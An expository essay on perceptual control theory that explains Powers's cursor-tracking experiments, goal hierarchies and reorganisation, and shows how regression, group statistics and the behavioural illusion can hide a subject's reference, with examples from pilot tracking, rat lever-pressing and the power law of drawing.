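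Powers blamed much of the confusion on the diagram in Norbert Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics*. An arrow labelled "input" enters the diagram from the left and meets a feedback arrow at a box that subtracts one signal from the other. The difference drives the rest of the system, and an arrow labelled "output" leaves on the right. A psychologist would naturally read "input" as "stimulus" and "output" as "response", and so see an ordinary stimulus-response device with some feedback added to adjust it.

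In engineers' control diagrams, the arrow labelled "input" is the reference. Engineers draw it coming from outside the system because someone outside sets it, as a driver sets a cruise control. The senses belong on the feedback path, where the system detects the state of what it controls. Wiener's diagram did not show disturbances. Powers and colleagues noted in 1960, in a comment in their list of references, that Wiener's "input" was their reference level.

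In Powers's redrawn version, a line separates the organism from its environment. The reference comes down from a higher system inside the organism, and the loop passes out through the muscles and back in through the senses. A stimulus can't reach the comparison directly, so it can only enter by disturbing something the organism already senses and may already be affecting. For example, a noise makes a room louder than a person wants, and the person shuts the window to make it quieter.

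### The cursor experiments

Powers tested these ideas with an apparatus like the one in the worked example. A practised subject sat at a screen holding a control stick that pivoted near the elbow. The screen showed a cursor, a short horizontal bar of light that could move up and down over a fixed grid of dots. Sixty times a second, a computer added the stick's position to a slowly changing random number, the disturbance, and put the cursor at the sum. The subject could see the cursor but could not sense the disturbance.

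Powers first used a smooth, regular disturbance, but a critic suggested that his subjects were memorising it, so he replaced it with a random sequence that would repeat only after 37,000 hours. Each run started with the disturbance at zero, so he could see where the subject held the cursor when nothing was pushing it. Then the disturbance began, and the run continued for about a minute.

In Experiment 1, Powers asked subjects to keep the cursor level with the middle row of dots. They kept it there with a typical deviation of about 2% of the full range. A plot of the stick's position over time was nearly a mirror image of the disturbance, although nobody had seen it. Powers fitted a simulated control system to the data and estimated that most practised subjects had a loop gain of at least 30. This is reasonably consistent with the 2% deviation, since a gain of 30 would leave about 3% of a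 steady disturbance uncorrected. Subjects did just as well in Experiment 2, when he let them choose another position.

The experimenter set the goal in Experiment 1, so the result shows good control but little about purpose. In Experiment 3, Powers let the subject choose any slow rhythm for the cursor and asked them to keep the same pattern throughout the run. While the disturbance was zero, the stick and the cursor moved in exactly the same way, so an observer could have said that the subject was moving either their hand or the cursor in a rhythm.

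When the disturbance began, the rhythm stayed on the screen and the hand started to move irregularly. The equations predict this, because with a high gain the output is close to r − d, so the hand must produce the rhythm minus whatever the computer is adding. The subject's reference was the pattern they saw, and they gave up the regular hand movement to keep it. The experiment also shows that a reference need not be a fixed value, since this one changed constantly.

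These experiments were demonstrations, not a survey of how people behave. Powers described typical results instead of reporting each subject's figures, and he judged by eye whether the rhythm had continued, a method he admitted was not good enough for serious work. But the effect in Experiment 3 is large enough to see on a plot, and anyone with a computer can repeat the experiment.

### Goals that set other goals

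If a reference comes from inside the agent, something must set it. In perceptual control theory, this is usually another control system. The higher system compares its own perception with its own reference, and its output is the reference for one or more systems below it rather than a muscle movement.

The cursor example shows why a higher system can't control a lower one by adding commands to its output. A command that added 10 to the stick's output would act as another disturbance, and the lower loop would cancel nearly all of it, leaving the cursor only 0.32 higher. Adding 10 to the reference moves the cursor by 9.68. Powers and colleagues concluded that the reference was the only workable place from which to control a control system.

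Cziko gives the example of a Mr Smith walking down the street to buy a newspaper. He wants the paper to check the closing share prices, and he wants the prices because he is saving to retire at sixty. Asking why he is doing something leads up the hierarchy, and asking how he does it leads down, to crossing the road, keeping his balance and tensing his leg muscles. If someone tells him that the shop has sold out but a vending machine in the other direction still has papers, he turns round. He still has the same reference for having a newspaper, and to meet it he changes his reference for where to walk.

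The question of what Mr Smith is doing therefore has more than one correct answer. Powers and his co-authors noted that an outside observer could interpret such a system at many levels, "each quite correctly". In Rajcic and Søgaard's puzzle about the mouse and the cheese, the narrower and broader goals can likewise both be correct if the mouse has a reference for each of them, with the higher ones setting the lower. An observer can still be wrong, for example by including the newspaper in the hierarchy when Mr Smith is really out for the exercise.

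Small hierarchies of this kind work on a computer. Powers built a simulated arm that keeps its fingertip on a moving target. Each of three visual systems has a reference of zero for the distance between fingertip and target in one dimension of space. These systems set the references of three lower systems that control the angles of the shoulder and elbow. A seventh system keeps the simulated figure facing the target. The program does not calculate in advance which joint angles would put the fingertip in the right place, whereas robot arms of the usual design had to.

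Powers made the much bolder claim that people have eleven levels. Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, tested part of this claim with 16 psychology students, later excluding two who could not do the task adequately. An object jumped around four positions in a circle on a screen, and its shape, its direction round the circle or the order of its sizes could change without warning. Students had to keep one of these constant, for example by keeping the shape a circle, and could undo any change by pressing a mouse button.

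At the fastest speed, with a new picture every 50 milliseconds, students controlled shape best, then direction, then order of size. Their control of the order improved significantly only when the display slowed from 200 to 450 milliseconds a picture. The button press was the same in all three tasks, so producing the movement cannot have been the only source of delay. Powers's levels predict the ranking of the tasks, since he placed sequences above movements and movements above shapes.

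Part of the difference could arise simply because a shape is visible in a single picture, while direction and order of size appear only over two or more. That could explain why shape was easiest, but not why direction was easier than order. The experiment gives good evidence that complicated things take longer to perceive, and so longer to control. It gives less evidence that higher systems set references for lower ones, because a person could perceive shapes, movements and sequences at different speeds without that arrangement. In 1993, Powers himself called a working model that matched many levels of real behaviour "still only a distant prospect".

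### The top of the hierarchy

The chain of "why" questions has to stop somewhere. Mr Smith may know why he wants to retire at sixty, but after a few more questions he will run out of answers. Powers wrote in the abstract of a *Science* paper that the highest references are inherited. Cziko also answers the last "why" with evolution. A robin looks for worms, while sparrows and finches eat seeds, and this difference need not come from anything the individual robin has experienced.

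The 1960 paper gives a more complicated account, in which an organism is born with reference levels for certain states of its own body, called intrinsic references. A separate system compares the body's actual states with these references, but it doesn't set the reference levels in the learned hierarchy. When the two differ, there is an intrinsic error, and the system makes random changes to the connections in the brain. The larger the error, the faster it makes them. If a change leads to behaviour that reduces the error, the changes slow down and stop, and the current connections remain. Powers called this process reorganisation.

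Powers (2009), in *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back*, contrasts reorganisation with reinforcement. In reinforcement, as with Skinner's pigeons, favourable events make behaviour persist, whereas in reorganisation unfavourable events make it change. A hungry animal first tries the ways it already knows of finding food. If these fail for long enough, the systems that look for food start to change at random and keep changing until the animal finds food or starves.

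Reorganisation can also deal with conflicts between goals. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, describe a child who wants both to stay close to safety and to explore. The two goals require different distances from the same place, so no single distance can satisfy both. On their account, trial and error changes the higher system that sets the two goals until the child finds a balance.

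The obvious objection is that random changes to a brain will nearly always make it worse. Powers acknowledged that for about twenty years he and his colleagues had assumed the process would somehow work. They were tempted to use it to answer every difficulty, much as people had once appealed to God's will. A 1980 book by Daniel Koshland about the bacterium *E. coli* changed his mind. The bacterium swims in a straight line for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It can't steer towards food, but it delays the next tumble if the concentration of food is rising and tumbles at once if it is falling. It travels towards the food only somewhat more slowly than it would if it could steer.

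Powers applied the same method to the strengths of the connections in a control system, which drift in one direction while the error is shrinking and switch to a new random direction when it grows. In one model with two adjustable quantities, this was 50 to 70 times as efficient as jumping at random. He also simulated 14 control systems learning to control the 14 joint angles of an arm. At the start, every system affected every joint, so the systems interfered with each other. Each system adjusted its own 14 connections according to whether its own error was growing or shrinking. By the end, most of the unwanted connections had disappeared and each system could control its own joint.

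This answers much of the objection about efficiency, although Powers said he didn't yet know what an environment must be like for the method to work. It doesn't explain where goals come from, because each of the 14 systems started with a joint angle to control and had to learn only how to control it. Powers suggested that when the highest existing level is no longer adequate, unused neurons might organise themselves into a new level with new things to control, but the arm simulation had only one level throughout.

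## How can the treatment of error remove the agent's reference from an experiment?

Powers thought that engineering psychologists had overlooked purpose in the experiments where it should have been easiest to see. In their standard task, compensatory tracking, a person uses a control to hold a moving cursor next to a fixed mark on a screen. Powers used a task of this kind in his own Experiment 1, but he objected to how researchers diagrammed and analysed the task. In a typical diagram, which he adapted from a 1974 book by E. Poulton, an arrow labelled "error" runs from the display into a box labelled "man".

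### The experimenter's target

The arrow stands for the distance between the cursor and the mark. Both the subject and the experimenter can see this distance, but it is an error only to someone who wants the cursor on the mark. A helmsman, for instance, may hold the compass reading several degrees east of the intended course because magnetic north lies west of true north.

Suppose a subject holds the cursor 10 millimetres above the mark. The experimenter sees an error of 10 millimetres but can't correct it, because the subject has the control stick and will cancel any push on the cursor. The experimenter can only stop the run and persuade the subject to aim for the mark. In practice, experimenters do this persuading before the first run, by instruction and demonstration.

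If the subject accepts the experimenter's target, the reference becomes zero. The task error (the distance from the experimenter's target) then equals the control error (the distance from the subject's own target), and the subject's equation, o = G(r − p), becomes o = −Gp. The output seems to depend only on the input, so the analyst can treat the person as a stimulus-response device and the data will fit. But the subject still has a reference, which is zero because the experimenter asked for zero. Powers wrote that in this kind of analysis the subject's purposive properties "drop from view", while those of the experimenter are "quietly incorporated".

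The engineers knew that they were setting the goal. Duane McRuer and Ezra Krendel, two leading modellers of human pilots, reviewed the field in a 1974 report for AGARD, a NATO advisory group on aerospace research. They wrote that instructions and briefing set the standard of performance the subject will use, and warned that a highly motivated subject might unintentionally push the results towards what the experimenter seemed to want. Powers agreed that the practice did engineers no harm. If the aim is to stop pilots crashing, the mistake amounts to a few wrong labels. It matters when someone uses the same analysis to find out what people are like, because an experiment that fixes the reference can't show that people can change it.

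Powers demonstrated that ability in Experiment 2. He asked subjects to hold the cursor in "some other position" as accurately as they could, and recorded where each subject put it before the disturbance began. The results were the same as in Experiment 1, except that the cursor stayed near a value other than zero. The apparatus had not changed and Powers had not named a position, so the subject must have determined the value. If an experimenter had kept measuring error from the middle row of dots, these subjects would have scored terribly, even though they controlled the cursor as well as subjects had in Experiment 1.

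Powers asked the subjects to pick a position and keep the cursor there, so they chose the position but not the task. The experiment shows that a person can set the value of a reference, but not that they would have cared about the cursor if nobody had asked. Powers also measured the starting position in Experiment 1, even though the instructions seemed to specify it, because subjects do not always put the cursor where the experimenter intended.

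### How a goal becomes a residual

A reference that stays constant, as in Experiment 2, is fairly easy to recover. If a subject with a gain of 30 wants the cursor at 10, they follow the rule o = 300 − 30p. An ordinary regression fits a straight line to the records of stick and cursor, and will find a slope of −30 and an intercept of 300. Dividing 300 by 30 gives the reference, 10. Powers expected something like this. He deliberately left room for an adjustable constant in his general equations and wrote that it would ultimately become the observable evidence of an inner purpose.

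The analyst loses this evidence by assuming that the subject has no offset, which forces the fitted line through zero. If the disturbance has a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), the slope is then almost exactly +1 instead of −30. Subtracting the averages from both records before fitting the line would give the correct slope but remove the reference value of 10.

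It is harder if the reference changes during the run and nobody records it. Suppose the person keeps changing their mind about where the cursor should be, so that r and d vary independently, each with a variance of 1. With a gain of 30, the solution for the output in the previous section becomes

o = 0.97r − 0.97d

An analyst who has records of the stick and the disturbance, but not of r, will fit the line o = −0.97d. This line correctly describes how the person counters the disturbance, but it explains only half the variance of the output. The residual is 0.97r, which is the person's goal at each moment, reduced by 3%. The analyst would report it as unexplained variation, even though this imaginary person's behaviour contains no noise.

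Something close to this would have happened in Experiment 3, in which subjects kept the cursor moving in a rhythm while the computer disturbed it. If an analyst had subtracted the part of the hand movements predictable from the disturbance, the remainder would have been the rhythm.

Regressing the stick on the cursor looks like a better way to find the person's rule, since the person sees the cursor and not the disturbance. But the result is worse. The cursor's position is p = (30r + d)/31, so the covariance of o and p (a measure of how far they vary together) is 30 × 29/31², or 870/961. The variance of p is 901/961. Dividing the first by the second gives the slope:

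870/901 = +0.97

The person's true rule has a slope of −30, because for any given reference they lower the stick by 30 millimetres for every millimetre the cursor rises. The regression gets both the size and the sign wrong, yet its R² (the proportion of the variance it explains) is 0.47, which many psychologists would consider a good fit. The sign is wrong because when the person wants the cursor higher, they raise the stick and the cursor rises with it. Statisticians call the error from leaving out the reference, r, omitted-variable bias. If the analyst adds r to the regression, it gives o = 30r − 30p with no residual.

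The bias occurs even when the reference varies less than the disturbance. With a constant reference, the slope is −30, and as the reference varies more, the slope moves through zero towards +1.

### The pilot's remnant

Engineers use the word "remnant" for the part of a pilot's behaviour that their equations don't account for. Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer, introduced the idea in Britain during the Second World War and applied it to people steering a power-driven gun. The AGARD report illustrates it with records from a professional instructor pilot, who used a stiff stick to make a machine's output follow a random-looking signal. In the task where the stick set the output's speed, the pilot's movements looked like the displayed error, scaled and delayed by 0.14 seconds, apart from some tiny "random wiggles". Engineers model the pilot as producing the scaled and delayed copy and count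 the wiggles as remnant.

McRuer and Krendel described the effect behind the false slope of +0.97 in their own terms. One common way to estimate a pilot's rule uses only the displayed error and the pilot's response. When the experimenter's signal is weak compared with the remnant, the estimate approaches the inverse of the aircraft's dynamics, with a minus sign because of how they define error. The engineer then ends up measuring the aircraft instead of the pilot. They called this perhaps the most common pitfall in the field.

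They also gave a better method, which compares both the error and the response with the signal that the experimenter supplied. In the cursor example, that signal is the disturbance. When the disturbance rises by 1, the stick falls by 30/31 on average and the cursor rises by 1/31. Dividing the stick's change by the cursor's gives −30, the person's true slope. The analyst doesn't need to know the reference to do this, as long as the reference varies independently of the disturbance. The analyst can then use the slope to calculate the reference at every moment, as p + o/30, from the same records that gave the misleading regression.

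The AGARD report lists four possible sources of remnant. The pilot may respond to something other than the experimenter's signal, respond nonlinearly, vary in behaviour over time, or add noise. McRuer and Krendel ruled out the first for simple tasks with only one signal, and concluded that random variation in the pilot's gain or reaction delay was the most likely source. They had good evidence for this. With many different machines, the remnant tended to be proportional to the variance of the displayed error, and there is no obvious reason why a changing goal would produce that pattern. Some remnant persisted when there was no signal to follow, but it was spread over a wide range of frequencies, which looks more like noise than a slowly changing goal.

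However, some of the remnant was deliberate. Pilots occasionally add a small regular oscillation, called dither, to their control movements to smooth out irregularities in the control system. On many flights, they also ignore small deviations and act only when the aircraft has strayed too far from a level that suits the mission. If a model assumes that the pilot always wants zero error, the dither will look like noise and the tolerance will look like weak control.

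Engineers can include the reference when they know what it is. With a pursuit display, which shows a moving target and the cursor separately, they model the pilot as responding both to the target and to the distance between it and the cursor. The experimenter moves the target, so the analysis contains a record of what the pilot has agreed to match. When the pilot follows the instructions, this largely answers Powers's complaint. But McRuer and Krendel cautioned against comparing displays by tracking error alone, because the pilot may have other criteria. For one difficult type of machine, there was evidence that pilots moved the controls less with a pursuit display and seemed to like it. A pilot who accepts slightly larger errors to save effort will get a worse score, even though they did what they intended.

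### Different people, different goals

Most psychological experiments compare groups of people instead of following one person. In the usual procedure, described in Marken's *You Say You Had a Revolution* (2009), the experimenter varies something in the surroundings and plots the average behaviour at each level. One classic experiment plotted the average time people took to say that two drawings showed the same object against the difference in angle between the drawings. Some people will want to be certain before they answer, and others will want to finish quickly. Analysis of variance, the standard statistical method, compares the differences between group averages with the spread of individuals within the groups. This spread, called the error term, includes differences in what people want.

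To see how much damage this does, suppose the computer pushes the cursor up by 5 for one group of three people and down by 5 for another. In each group, one person wants the cursor at −10, one at 0 and one at 10. All six have a gain of 30.

| Where the person wants the cursor | Stick when the push is up | Stick when the push is down |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14.5 | −4.8 |
| 0 | −4.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 14.5 |
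| Group average | −4.8 | 4.8 |

Analysis of variance compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them. In this experiment the ratio is 1.5, and with six people it would have to reach about 7.7 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The experimenter would find no clear evidence that the push affected what people did, even though each person cancelled 97% of it. The variation within the groups, which the analysis treats as error, comes entirely from differences in people's goals. Adding more people would make the effect significant, but goals would still account for the same large share of the variation.

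A better design would put the same three people through both conditions. Each person moves the stick by 9.7 between conditions, so the effect of the push is now clear. Each person's average stick position, which is −9.7, 0 or 9.7, is also a good estimate of their goal. Mixed models, which can fit a separate intercept for each person, do the same for larger and messier sets of data. Marken objects that the model behind these statistics treats causation as running one way, from the environment to behaviour. Psychologists do usually interpret it that way, but a researcher who can measure the person's reference can add it to the model. A separate intercept does not help, though, when a person changes goals halfway through.

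Averaging can also produce a goal that no subject has. If half the subjects hold the cursor at 10 and half at −10, the average position is 0. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, calls the subject of such research the "average animal", which is "not found in the woods". Yin argues that when individuals respond inconsistently to a stimulus, psychologists blame noise or a change of context and average over more individuals until a relation appears.

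Physiologists had another way of getting consistent responses. Yin reports that Charles Sherrington, a pioneer in the study of reflexes, found that awake, intact animals behaved too variably, so he often used animals whose brains could no longer influence their movements. Nineteenth-century physiologists put acid on the skin of frogs with severed spinal cords, and the frogs reliably wiped it off. Yin suggests that such a frog has a constant reference of nearly zero for acid on its skin. With the reference constant, the wiping looks like a simple response to a stimulus, just as tracking does when every subject has agreed to aim for the mark.

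The psychologist Philip Runkel called group statistics "casting nets". According to a review by Kodish (2008), *An Epochal and Generally Unrecognized Masterpiece*, Runkel drew the sweeping conclusion that we can't learn anything specific about individuals from these methods. The regression of stick on cursor shows why he worried. Suppose each data point comes from a different person with their own constant goal. The arithmetic is the same as before, so the group's regression line has a slope of +0.97, even though every person follows a rule with a slope of −30.

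Runkel's conclusion is too strong for groups whose members are alike in the relevant way. If everyone wants the cursor on the mark and has a similar gain, the average describes each of them well. Group statistics are also the right tool for some questions. An army choosing between two gunsights, for instance, may care only about how many gunners will hit the target.

### Telling noise from a change of mind

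Some residual variation is noise. As Gollee, Gawthrop and colleagues (2017) explain in *Visuo‐manual tracking*, the force of a voluntary muscle contraction fluctuates, and more so when the contraction is stronger, partly because the nerve cells driving the muscle fire irregularly. Sensory cells fire irregularly too. Powers himself added about 2% random noise to a simulation whose results he could hardly distinguish from a real subject's.

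An analyst can't separate noise from a wandering reference using the equations alone. If the muscles add some noise n to the output, the person's rule becomes o = G(r − p) + n, which is the same as o = G[(r + n/G) − p]. An analyst who works out the reference from the records will get r + n/G without knowing how much of it is n/G. Sensory noise causes the same difficulty, because seeing the cursor 2 millimetres higher than it is has the same effect on the stick as wanting it 2 millimetres lower.

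The size of the residual can help distinguish muscle noise from a change in the reference. The loop cancels most slow muscle noise, as it would any other disturbance, but the cursor closely follows a change in the reference. So if a practised subject's cursor slowly wanders by 10 millimetres, muscle noise is an unlikely cause. With a gain of 30, the noise would have to be large enough to move the hand 310 millimetres if nothing corrected it. This argument doesn't apply to fast tremor, which is over before the person can react.

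Repetition also helps, but only if the person aims for the same pattern each time. Random noise differs from run to run, so averaging ten runs should shrink it to about a third, while the pattern the person intends will remain.

Another approach is to change the goal and see whether the supposed noise changes with it. Gollee and colleagues did this with twelve adults, who used a joystick to control an unstable dot on a screen. The disturbance contained only 100 frequencies, so any joystick movement at the frequencies in between was remnant. In one condition, participants had to keep the dot as close to the centre as possible. In another, they had to keep it as still as possible, wherever it was. In a third, they had to wait as long as they could before intervening, provided the dot stayed on the screen.

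A noise-free linear model of the person accounted for about 36% of the power in the joystick signal (how much the joystick moved) when participants aimed for the centre, and only 8% when they waited. When position stopped mattering, the amount of noise needed to explain the remnant rose fourfold at frequencies below one cycle every ten seconds, and hardly changed above about one cycle every three seconds. Ordinary sensory and motor noise covers a broad range of frequencies, so it can't easily explain a rise concentrated at low ones. In earlier experiments, the remnant was much the same, relative to the size of the displayed signal, for different machines and disturbances, but Gollee and colleagues note that the instructions in those experiments had not been varied. This weakens the case for treating the remnant as a fixed property of the person's nervous system.

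The extra slow movement is what we would expect if participants let their preferred position drift once nobody had asked them to keep the dot in the centre. Gollee and colleagues explained it with a model in which the person acts on a prediction for a fraction of a second or longer, and looks at the dot again only when the prediction has become too inaccurate. This model contained no noise and accounted for 77 to 87% of the joystick's power, depending on the condition. It therefore seems that much of the remnant could come from when people choose to correct the dot, rather than from noise or changes in where they want it. However, the team fitted the amount of movement at each frequency and not its timing, so their result doesn't rule out that the reference also drifted.

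The most direct check is to disturb the cursor after it has moved. Suppose it has drifted from 0 to 10, and the computer then pushes it up slightly. The person will bring it back to about 10 if their reference has changed to 10, but to 0 if a burst of muscle noise had carried it there. A lasting misjudgement of the cursor's height could still look like a change of goal, but the experimenter can make that less likely by giving the person something fixed to compare the cursor with, as Powers did with his grid of dots.

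## Can a regular stimulus-response relation tell us nothing about the agent?

A reference that changes during an experiment can end up in a statistical model's residual, but the behaviour the model does explain can also mislead. Powers pointed out in 1978 that a strong, regular relation between a stimulus and a response may reflect only the agent's surroundings and nothing about how the agent works. He used the term "behavioural illusion" for the mistake of reading such a relation as a description of the agent.

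It follows from the equation for the agent's input, p = g(o) + h(d), where g is the feedback function and h is the rule by which the disturbance affects the input. If the gain is high and the reference is steady, the agent keeps p very close to r. So g(o) is close to r − h(d), and

o ≈ g⁻¹(r − h(d))

Here g⁻¹, the inverse of the feedback function, gives the output needed to produce any given effect. The agent function, f, no longer appears in the equation. An experimenter who varies the disturbance and records the output will find a regular relation, but its shape comes from g and h, which are physical facts about the environment.

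Suppose again that someone is using a stick to hold a cursor at a steady height while a computer pushes the cursor around. This time the stick moves the cursor k millimetres for each millimetre the stick travels, and k can vary. The person moves the stick G millimetres for each millimetre of error, so the loop gain is Gk. When the computer pushes the cursor up by 10 millimetres, the person lowers the stick by 10G/(1 + Gk) millimetres.

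| Person's sensitivity (G) | Power of the stick (k) | How far the stick moves |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 9.7 |
| 60 | 1 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 18.8 |

Doubling the person's sensitivity changes the response by less than 2%, while doubling the power of the stick nearly halves it. An online demonstration called *Behavioral Illusion* shows this with a game in which the player uses a mouse to keep a spider inside a box. Halfway through, without a break, the mouse becomes more powerful. A graph then shows that the player pushed back hard against each of the spider's pushes in the first half and much less in the second. Anyone who didn't know the mouse had changed might conclude that the player had become less afraid of the spider.

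The reference, r, is still in the equation. If the observer knows the feedback function and can see the agent's output when there is no disturbance, they can estimate the reference well. The illusion therefore hides how the agent works more than what it wants. But an observer who takes the relation for a simple reflex has no reason to look for a reference.

### The bird and the bug

Powers's example was a bird that can't move its eyes in its head. If someone moves a bug across its line of sight, the bird turns its head about one degree for every degree the bug moves. In a stimulus-response account, the bug's image on the retina excites nerves, which make the muscles turn the head by the right amount. But if the head follows the bug perfectly, the image stays where it is on the retina, and the nerves have nothing to respond to.

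Powers's conclusion that this account contradicts itself is slightly too strong, because no head follows a bug perfectly. With a loop gain of 30, the image would slip by about a thirtieth of a degree for each degree the bug moved, and that slip could drive the muscles. The one-to-one match comes from geometry, since turning the head by one degree shifts the image by one degree. Even if the bird's muscles tired or responded unevenly, its head would turn by almost the same amount as long as the gain stayed high.

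In Experiment 4, Powers tested this by changing the physics of his tracking task. The computer put a curved link between the stick and the cursor:

g(o) = Ao + Bo³

He chose A and B so that, per unit of travel from the centre, the stick had a third as much effect near the centre as at the edge. With the edge at 1, the link is g(o) = o/3 + 2o³/3. Cancelling a disturbance of 1 then takes a stick movement of 1, but cancelling one of 0.25 takes a movement of 0.5. Someone who plotted the stick against the disturbance might propose a psychological law that people respond less and less to each additional unit of disturbance.

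The subjects' movements followed the curve that Powers had calculated by inverting the link. They kept the cursor as steady as before, and most didn't notice any difference. In a more extreme version, the link reversed direction near the centre, so the usual correction increased the error there. A few subjects complained that the handle was broken or the computer was faulty, but they performed as well as the others. The subjects skipped quickly over the reversed stretch, and elsewhere their movements again matched the inverse of the link. A simulated control system did the same, whether its own rule was straight or curved.

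### Causes without correlations

In these cursor experiments, the correlation between the disturbance and the stick was normally above 0.99, ignoring its sign. The correlation between the controlled cursor and either the disturbance or the stick was normally below 0.1. By the usual standards, a psychologist would conclude that the cursor had nothing to do with the person's hand movements, even though the disturbance could affect the person only through the cursor.

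The simple rule o = G(r − p) doesn't predict this. If it held exactly and the reference was constant, every change in the cursor would come with an opposite change in the stick, G times as large, so their correlation would be −1 however small the changes were. Noise could explain some of the discrepancy, because the disturbance moves a well-controlled cursor so little that even slight noise can hide the effect. But Powers's data also suggested that people's output keeps building up while an error lasts, as the simulated cruise control's did.

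Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that works in this way. Its rule is

rate of change of o = k(r − p)

where k is now the controller's own gain, which Kennaway set at 100 per second. The controller could correct an error in about a hundredth of a second, while the disturbance varied smoothly over about a second. Kennaway ran it for 1,000 simulated seconds with the reference at zero, then again with a reference that varied as much as the disturbance but independently of it.

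| Correlation between | Constant reference | Varying reference |
|---|---|---|
| Output and disturbance | −0.999 | −0.718 |
| Output and perception | 0.002 | 0.718 |
| Output and control error | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Perception and disturbance | 0.043 | −0.031 |
| Perception and reference | none defined | 0.998 |

Kennaway treats correlations smaller than about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. By that standard, the output in both runs is uncorrelated with the control error, even though the error is the only thing that directly drives it.

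The error sets how fast the output changes, not how large it is. Over a long period, a quantity that stays within limits has no correlation with its own rate of change, so the error has no correlation with the output. For example, the tide passes any given height once on the way up for each time on the way down, so its height doesn't tell you whether it is rising or falling. Mathematically, the integral of x times its rate of change is half the change in x², which is zero if x ends where it began.

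When the reference varies, the output is close to r − d. The reference and the disturbance each contribute half of the output's variance, so its correlation with each is about 0.7 in magnitude. The output now correlates positively with the perception, the same misleading sign as in the regression of stick on cursor.

Kennaway criticised a family of methods that infer causes from correlations in non-experimental data. Many of these methods assume "faithfulness", which means, roughly, that causally connected variables are correlated unless the causal structure itself rules this out. Control systems violate this assumption. A cause can stay hidden only if its effects along different paths cancel exactly, which is very unlikely to happen by chance, but a control system produces this cancellation as part of its normal operation. The cancellation persists when the gain changes, and collecting more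 data doesn't remove it.

Given the records from the first run, a method that assumes faithfulness would draw an arrow between the disturbance and the output and leave the perception unconnected. The result would be the stimulus-response account of the bird, which leaves out the retina. Many of these methods exclude causal loops from the start, which could be a reason not to apply them to control systems at all. Kennaway also examined several attempts to extend them to loops and to systems that change over time, and found that their assumptions still ruled out control systems.

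Measuring most of the disturbance doesn't help much either. In the simulation, the perception p is exactly the output o plus the disturbance d. But when Kennaway split the disturbance so that an analyst could measure the part responsible for 90% of its variance, the output plus the measured part had a correlation of only 0.13 with the perception, because the unmeasured part, though small, was much larger than the variations in the perception.

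The records still contain the controller's rule. If the reference is constant, plotting the perception against the rate of change of the output, instead of the output itself, gives a straight line. The analyst has to think of making this plot and must have taken measurements often enough. Kennaway illustrates the second condition with a capacitor, an electrical component in which the current depends on how fast the voltage is changing. Frequent measurements of a randomly varying voltage and its current trace out smooth paths, but widely spaced ones give a cloud of points with no information about how the two are related.

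### Working for food

Powers applied the same analysis to animals that press a lever for food. On a fixed-ratio schedule, the animal gets one pellet for every n presses, so the feedback function is division by n. Suppose a rat controls how often it gets food and its reference is 2 pellets a minute. It will press 20 times a minute if each pellet takes 10 presses, and 80 times a minute if each takes 40. This proportion comes from the schedule, although it looks like a law of motivation by which animals work harder when food is harder to get.

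Powers described this increase as a well-known observation from experiments that trained animals to press at very high rates. His equations also predict that if the experimenter adds free food, the rat should make only enough presses to supply the rest, and should stop when the free food alone reaches 2 pellets a minute. He cited earlier experimental work that agreed with this. A drop in pressing is weak evidence for his account, because almost any theory would predict that a well-fed rat presses less. The size of the drop is a better test. At 40 presses a pellet, one free pellet a minute should cut the rate from 80 to 40 presses a minute.

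The proportional law can't hold at every ratio. Animals typically press faster as the ratio rises from a low value, but when it gets too high they pause longer, press less and may stop altogether. Behavioural researchers call this ratio strain.

Imperfect control explains part of it. Suppose the rat makes 100 presses a minute for each pellet per minute that its intake falls below its reference. The loop gain is then 100/n, so control weakens as the ratio n rises. At 10 presses per pellet, the rat makes 18 presses a minute, close to the 20 that perfect control would need. At 100 presses per pellet, it makes 100 a minute instead of 200, and at 1,000 it makes 182 a minute instead of 2,000. The press rate levels off and the rat gets much less food, but the rate never falls.

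To explain the fall, the model needs something more, such as fatigue or a competing goal of resting. Powers allowed for this in a footnote saying that excessive effort on extreme schedules would introduce a disturbance. That is plausible, but unless someone works out beforehand how much effort is excessive, the model can fit any curve that rises and then falls, wherever the peak is.

An observer can also infer one property of the animal from its rate of pressing. If two rats each get a pellet for every 10 presses, and the first presses 20 times a minute and the second 30, the schedule can't explain the difference. On Powers's account, the first rat has a reference of 2 pellets a minute and the second a reference of 3.

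### The power law of drawing

Researchers have disagreed more sharply over a law about drawing. In the 1890s, Alfred Binet used an electric pen that burned marks into paper at regular intervals, and saw that the marks were closer together where the line curved more tightly. In *Drawing ellipses in water*, Catavitello, Ivanenko and colleagues (2016) recount how later work turned this into an equation. The pen's speed, V, is roughly proportional to the cube root of the curve's radius, R, so the pen moves at about half the speed in a bend with an eighth of the radius. Researchers have since found similar relations in walking, eye movements and crawling fly larvae. Many see the law as a clue to how the nervous system plans movements or how muscles and joints carry them out.

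Richard Marken and Dennis Shaffer argued in 2017 that it is a behavioural illusion. They defended the argument in a reply to critics, Marken and Shaffer (2018), in *The power law as behavioral illusion*. From the standard formulas for speed and curvature, it follows that

V = R^(1/3) × D^(1/3)

where D is another quantity calculated from the velocity and acceleration of the pen. This equation is true of every curved movement. Researchers usually fit a line relating the logarithm of V to the logarithm of R and leave out D. Marken and Shaffer said that the fitted exponent must then be a third, plus a bias that depends on how D and R vary together.

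The critics replied that an equation true of every movement can't explain why some movements follow the law and others don't. A car going round an oval track at constant speed has an exponent of zero, because its speed doesn't depend on the bend. The equation still holds, because D falls just enough to cancel any increase in R. Marken and Shaffer themselves confirmed that the planets don't follow the law either. Martin Taylor argued in *Comments on Marken and Shaffer* (2018) that putting D back into the analysis removes the effect of R and leaves only the statement that log V equals log V.

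The critics are right that the mathematics doesn't force the exponent to be a third, and real movements vary. *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements during the drawing of memory-guided trajectories* (Tyler, 2025) reports that when blind and blindfolded people drew from memory, their speed hardly depended on curvature in shallow bends, but elsewhere the exponent approached about 1. We need to explain why D is so often nearly unrelated to curvature when living things move.

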